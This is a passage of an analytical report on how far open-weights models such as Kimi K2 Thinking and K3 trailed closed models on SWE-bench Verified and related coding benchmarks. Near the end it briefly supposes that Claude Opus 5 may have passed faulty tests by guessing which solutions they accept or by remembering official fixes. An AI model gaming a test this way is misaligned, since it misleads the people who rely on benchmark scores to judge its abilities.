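The seven models scored 3.0 points lower on average in mini-SWE-agent than in SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7.6 points, close to the 7.2-point gap between Anthropic's figure and Vals AI's, so the harness may explain nearly all of that gap. K2 Thinking's gap is 11.1 points, larger than any drop in the table, so the harness could explain all of it only if K2 Thinking were more sensitive to the change than all seven models. That is possible, since Moonshot also rewrote the prompt and adjusted the tools, but K2.5 lost only 2.4 points.

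Losing the model's earlier reasoning between tool calls could account for a few more points. MiniMax's M2 lost 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified that way. When SWE-rebench kept GPT-5's reasoning at the medium setting, the model scored 41.2%. SWE-rebench doesn't give the medium score without the reasoning, but it was already higher than the high setting's 36.3%, so the gain was less than five points. CAISI says it preserved reasoning when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026, but neither CAISI nor Vals AI says whether it did so for K2 Thinking.

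A limit on steps, time or tokens would hurt K2 Thinking more than GPT-5, because K2 Thinking uses many more tokens. The only direct test of a step limit found a small effect, but it used GPT-5 rather than K2 Thinking. SWE-rebench doubled the limit from 80 steps to 160, and GPT-5's score at its high setting rose from 36.3% to 38.3%. Vals AI mentions no step or time limit, and it allowed long attempts, since K2 Thinking averaged 27 minutes per task.

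Faulty hosting, such as a server that mishandles tool calls, is harder to rule out. Vals AI doesn't say who hosted K2 Thinking, but the service was slow. DeepSeek-V3.2 used more tokens per task than K2 Thinking but finished in about nine minutes. K2.5, which is the same size as K2 Thinking, processed 1.17 million tokens in less than six minutes, about a third of K2 Thinking's time per token. Slow servers can still return correct answers, but overloaded ones may time out or cut replies short.

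Third-party hosting is less likely to explain CAISI's 56.2%. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the open-weights models, ran them on its own cloud servers, and checked the set-up by reproducing the developer's scores on other benchmarks. If it did the same with K2 Thinking, another company's mistakes can't explain the score. In the same evaluation, K2 Thinking also scored 83.8% on the science test GPQA, against 86.9% for GPT-5, and 93.1% on a mathematics competition, against 91.8% for GPT-5. A badly damaged copy of the model would probably have done worse. But those tests only ask set questions, so they wouldn't expose a fault in the tool calls that a coding agent depends on.

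## How close did this put open-weights models to closed ones in software engineering?

On SWE-bench Verified, K2 Thinking put open-weights models about five and a half months behind closed ones. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released 168 days before K2 Thinking, had a reported score of 72.7%, compared with K2 Thinking's 71.3%. Results on a test with longer programming tasks suggest a lag of nearly seven months. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had almost caught up on SWE-bench Verified, but the best models were by then solving nearly all of its tasks, so the benchmark could no longer rank them.

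### Counting the lag in months

An open-weights model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to match its score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports 72.7% for Sonnet 4 and 72.5% for the larger Opus 4. Both launched on 22 May 2025, according to Willison's *Live blog* (2025).

OpenAI had already announced a slightly higher score than K2 Thinking's 71.3%. According to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*, o3 scored 71.7%. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the announcement on 20 December 2024, 321 days before K2 Thinking's release. But OpenAI (2025) did not release o3 until 16 April 2025, and the December figure may not apply to the released version. Counting from the announcement also compares a preview of o3 with the finished release of K2 Thinking.

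The same calculation works with scores from a single harness:

| Source of scores | K2 Thinking | Earlier closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 71.3% | Claude Sonnet 4, 72.7% (22 May 2025) | 168 days |
| CAISI | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, 66.7% (22 May 2025) | at least 168 days |
| Vals AI | 60.2% | GPT-5, 69.0% (7 August 2025) | at least 91 days |

The lag at Vals AI is shorter mainly because Vals AI lists no Claude 4 models. Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5 in CAISI's test, so it would probably have scored above 60.2% at Vals AI too, making the lag there 168 days as well.

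The older closed models were also well ahead of K2 Thinking in both independent tests, so open-weights models took longer to catch up with them. GLM-4.7 was probably the first open-weights model to pass GPT-5's score at Vals AI, with 69.4%. Z.ai released it in late December 2025, about four and a half months after GPT-5.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reached a similar figure without a formula. His Interconnects post *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* put the gap in raw performance at "4-6+ months". He added that Chinese companies release their models faster, while Anthropic sometimes takes months. If so, comparing release dates understates how far apart the companies were internally.

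### What closed models did next

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, twelve days after K2 Thinking. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) reported that it scored 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about five points above K2 Thinking and one point below Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic set a higher mark on 24 November with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 points while using 48% fewer output tokens. The gap to Sonnet 4.5's published 77.2% is only 3.7 points, so Anthropic presumably used a slightly different Sonnet result for that comparison.

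In 18 days, the gap between K2 Thinking and the best reported score grew from 5.9 points to 9.6, or 48 tasks. In Vals AI's tests, both new models scored 16.2 points higher than K2 Thinking. Neither release changes the 168-day figure, which depends only on when closed models first reached K2 Thinking's level, but both raised the level the next open-weights model had to reach.

### Another "DeepSeek moment"?

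In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with R1, an open-weights reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked whether K2 Thinking was another such moment. A partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures went further and called it a "turning point in AI", according to Thorbecke (2025), in *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?*

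Part of the excitement was about the model's training cost, which CNBC had reported as only $4.6 million. *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said the number wasn't official and that no single figure could cover the failed experiments behind a model.

The best independent evidence for the enthusiasts came from Artificial Analysis. K2 Thinking scored 67 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Only GPT-5 scored higher, and the next open-weights models scored 61. K2 Thinking also scored 93% on a test in which the model acts as a telecoms customer-service agent, the highest result the firm had measured.

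K2 Thinking's coding results were less impressive. It came sixth on Terminal-Bench Hard, seventh on SciCode and second on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. It was first or joint first among open-weights models on all three. These results support calling it the best open-weights coding model of early November, but they don't support the claim that it had overtaken closed models at coding.

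Kimi K2 Thinking also held its high place on the overall index only briefly. VentureBeat (2025) reported a score of 73 for Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists scores of 70 for both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5.

K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens on the index, about twice as many as GPT-5. At Moonshot's standard rate, the run still cost only $356, compared with $913 for GPT-5 and $41 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, also from DeepLearning.AI. But Artificial Analysis measured the standard service at about eight tokens a second, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 21 minutes. Moonshot's faster service produced about 50 tokens a second and raised the cost of the run to $1,172, more than GPT-5's.

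CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind leading American models in software engineering. Its 1.4-point lead over DeepSeek V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with a modest improvement.

CAISI also found that, a month after release, K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Downloads don't reliably indicate coding ability, since gpt-oss solved far fewer SWE-bench tasks than K2 Thinking in CAISI's own test. Few people own a machine that can run a 594-gigabyte model, and the download count excludes everyone who used it through a hosting company.

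For software engineering, the evidence better supports CAISI's reading. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1. Lambert, however, reported a widespread view that open models had never been so close to the closed frontier, and called it "pretty true".

### Longer programming tasks

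Most SWE-bench Verified tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, so the benchmark provides little evidence about longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range, with over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

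K2 Thinking's time horizon was 58 minutes, compared with 2 hours 2 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5. K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by 3.6 points in Moonshot's table, but the tasks it could handle were less than half as long. Later in November, Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes. The first closed models above 58 minutes were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, 204 days before K2 Thinking.

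These estimates are rough, partly because METR ran K2 Thinking through an outside host, Novita AI, whose service could have affected the result. *How to game the METR plot* also warns against using METR's results to compare the progress of open and closed models, because only 14 tasks were in the length range that mattered most for models of that period.

The forum user louismegatron argued that two runs of K2 Thinking could often match a leading closed model for less money. The argument relied on a formula for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves 40% of tasks in one attempt would therefore solve 64% in two.

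Another user objected that the attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks an ability the task requires will fail every time. louismegatron checked the results task by task and found that K2 Thinking almost always failed on tasks beyond a certain length, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes succeeded. Repeated attempts might still help on tasks that K2 Thinking sometimes solves, if someone or something can recognise the correct answer.

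### What SWE-bench Verified misses

Real projects also involve vague requests and decisions about what to build. In *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026), five open-weights models each tried to build the same phone app from a written description. Kimi K2.5, compressed to three bits per parameter, produced the most complete app. GLM-5.1 had the best SWE-bench Pro score of the five, but it made the app depend on an outside service, Firebase, which left it unusable. DeepSeek-V3.2 put the main file in the wrong folder. One app isn't enough to show that K2.5 is better at programming than the others. But the failures came from misreading the request and joining the parts badly, and short bug repairs hardly test for these problems.

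Some of the benchmark's tasks are also faulty. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% contain errors, or 25 to 50 tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead. It had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. The rate is probably lower among the other tasks, because models failed those less often.

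OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. If a hidden test requires a function name that the bug report never mentions, a model working only from the report will usually fail, but one that has memorized the official fix can pass.

Faulty tests lower every model's score, so they don't necessarily distort a comparison between models. Contamination can distort one, and outsiders can't correct for it because developers don't disclose their full training data. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. The larger gap on private benchmarks could mean that open models gained more from familiar tests, or only that the private tests measure different skills.

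### From K2 Thinking to K3

Moonshot's later models improved quickly. These are Vals AI's final results, all from the same minimal harness:

| Model | All tasks | Under 15 minutes | 1 to 4 hours | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 78% | 19% | $0.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 85% | 31% | $0.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.2% | 88% | 40% | $0.27 |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4% | 92% | 93% | $0.76 |
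| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 100% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 90% | $1.29 |

K2.5, released in late January 2026, scored the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was then four months old. K2.6 scored within one task of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5.

K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, was a much larger step. Fortune (2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months. In Vals AI's tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 88.6%, and finished 2.8 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from the previous month.

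Moonshot made bolder claims for K3 than for K2 Thinking, saying that K3 "substantially outperformed" both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These results support the claim about Opus 4.8 far better than the one about GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios cautioned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate K3's reliability.

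### Why near-equal scores don't mean equal ability

In Vals AI's table of 1 September 2026, Opus 5 solved 485 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved 482. That three-task gap is about as much as K2 0905's score typically varied from one run to the next. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the best models were so close to 100% that there was little left to measure.

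Even without that noise, the two models could differ greatly. Suppose one can reliably finish a week-long project and the other fails after a day. Both could still fix nearly every bug that takes an engineer half an hour, and so get almost the same score.

The tasks that remain unsolved may not be the hardest ones either. K3 did about as well on tasks that take one to four hours as on those that take under 15 minutes, whereas K2 Thinking's success rate fell from 78% to 19%. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in all, so if OpenAI was right about the 82 faulty tasks, Opus 5 passed at least 67 of them. Some of those tasks' tests may accept certain correct solutions and reject others, and Opus 5 may have guessed which solutions they accept. It may also have remembered the official fixes. In either case, the last few points are a poor measure of engineering skill.

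The models still differ on harder tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a family of open models that, despite the name, are not Moonshot's. The largest scored highest of the open-weights models compared on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests understanding of a whole codebase and was run without internet access. It came second to GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and roughly tied with two other open-weights models on SWE-bench Pro. On SciCode it was further behind the best open-weights models. The ranking therefore depends on the kind of programming, and one coding score can't measure the gap between open-weights and closed models.

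A broader measure suggests that a lag remained in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weights models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of capabilities, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The average gap over that period was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Neither estimate is specific to software engineering.
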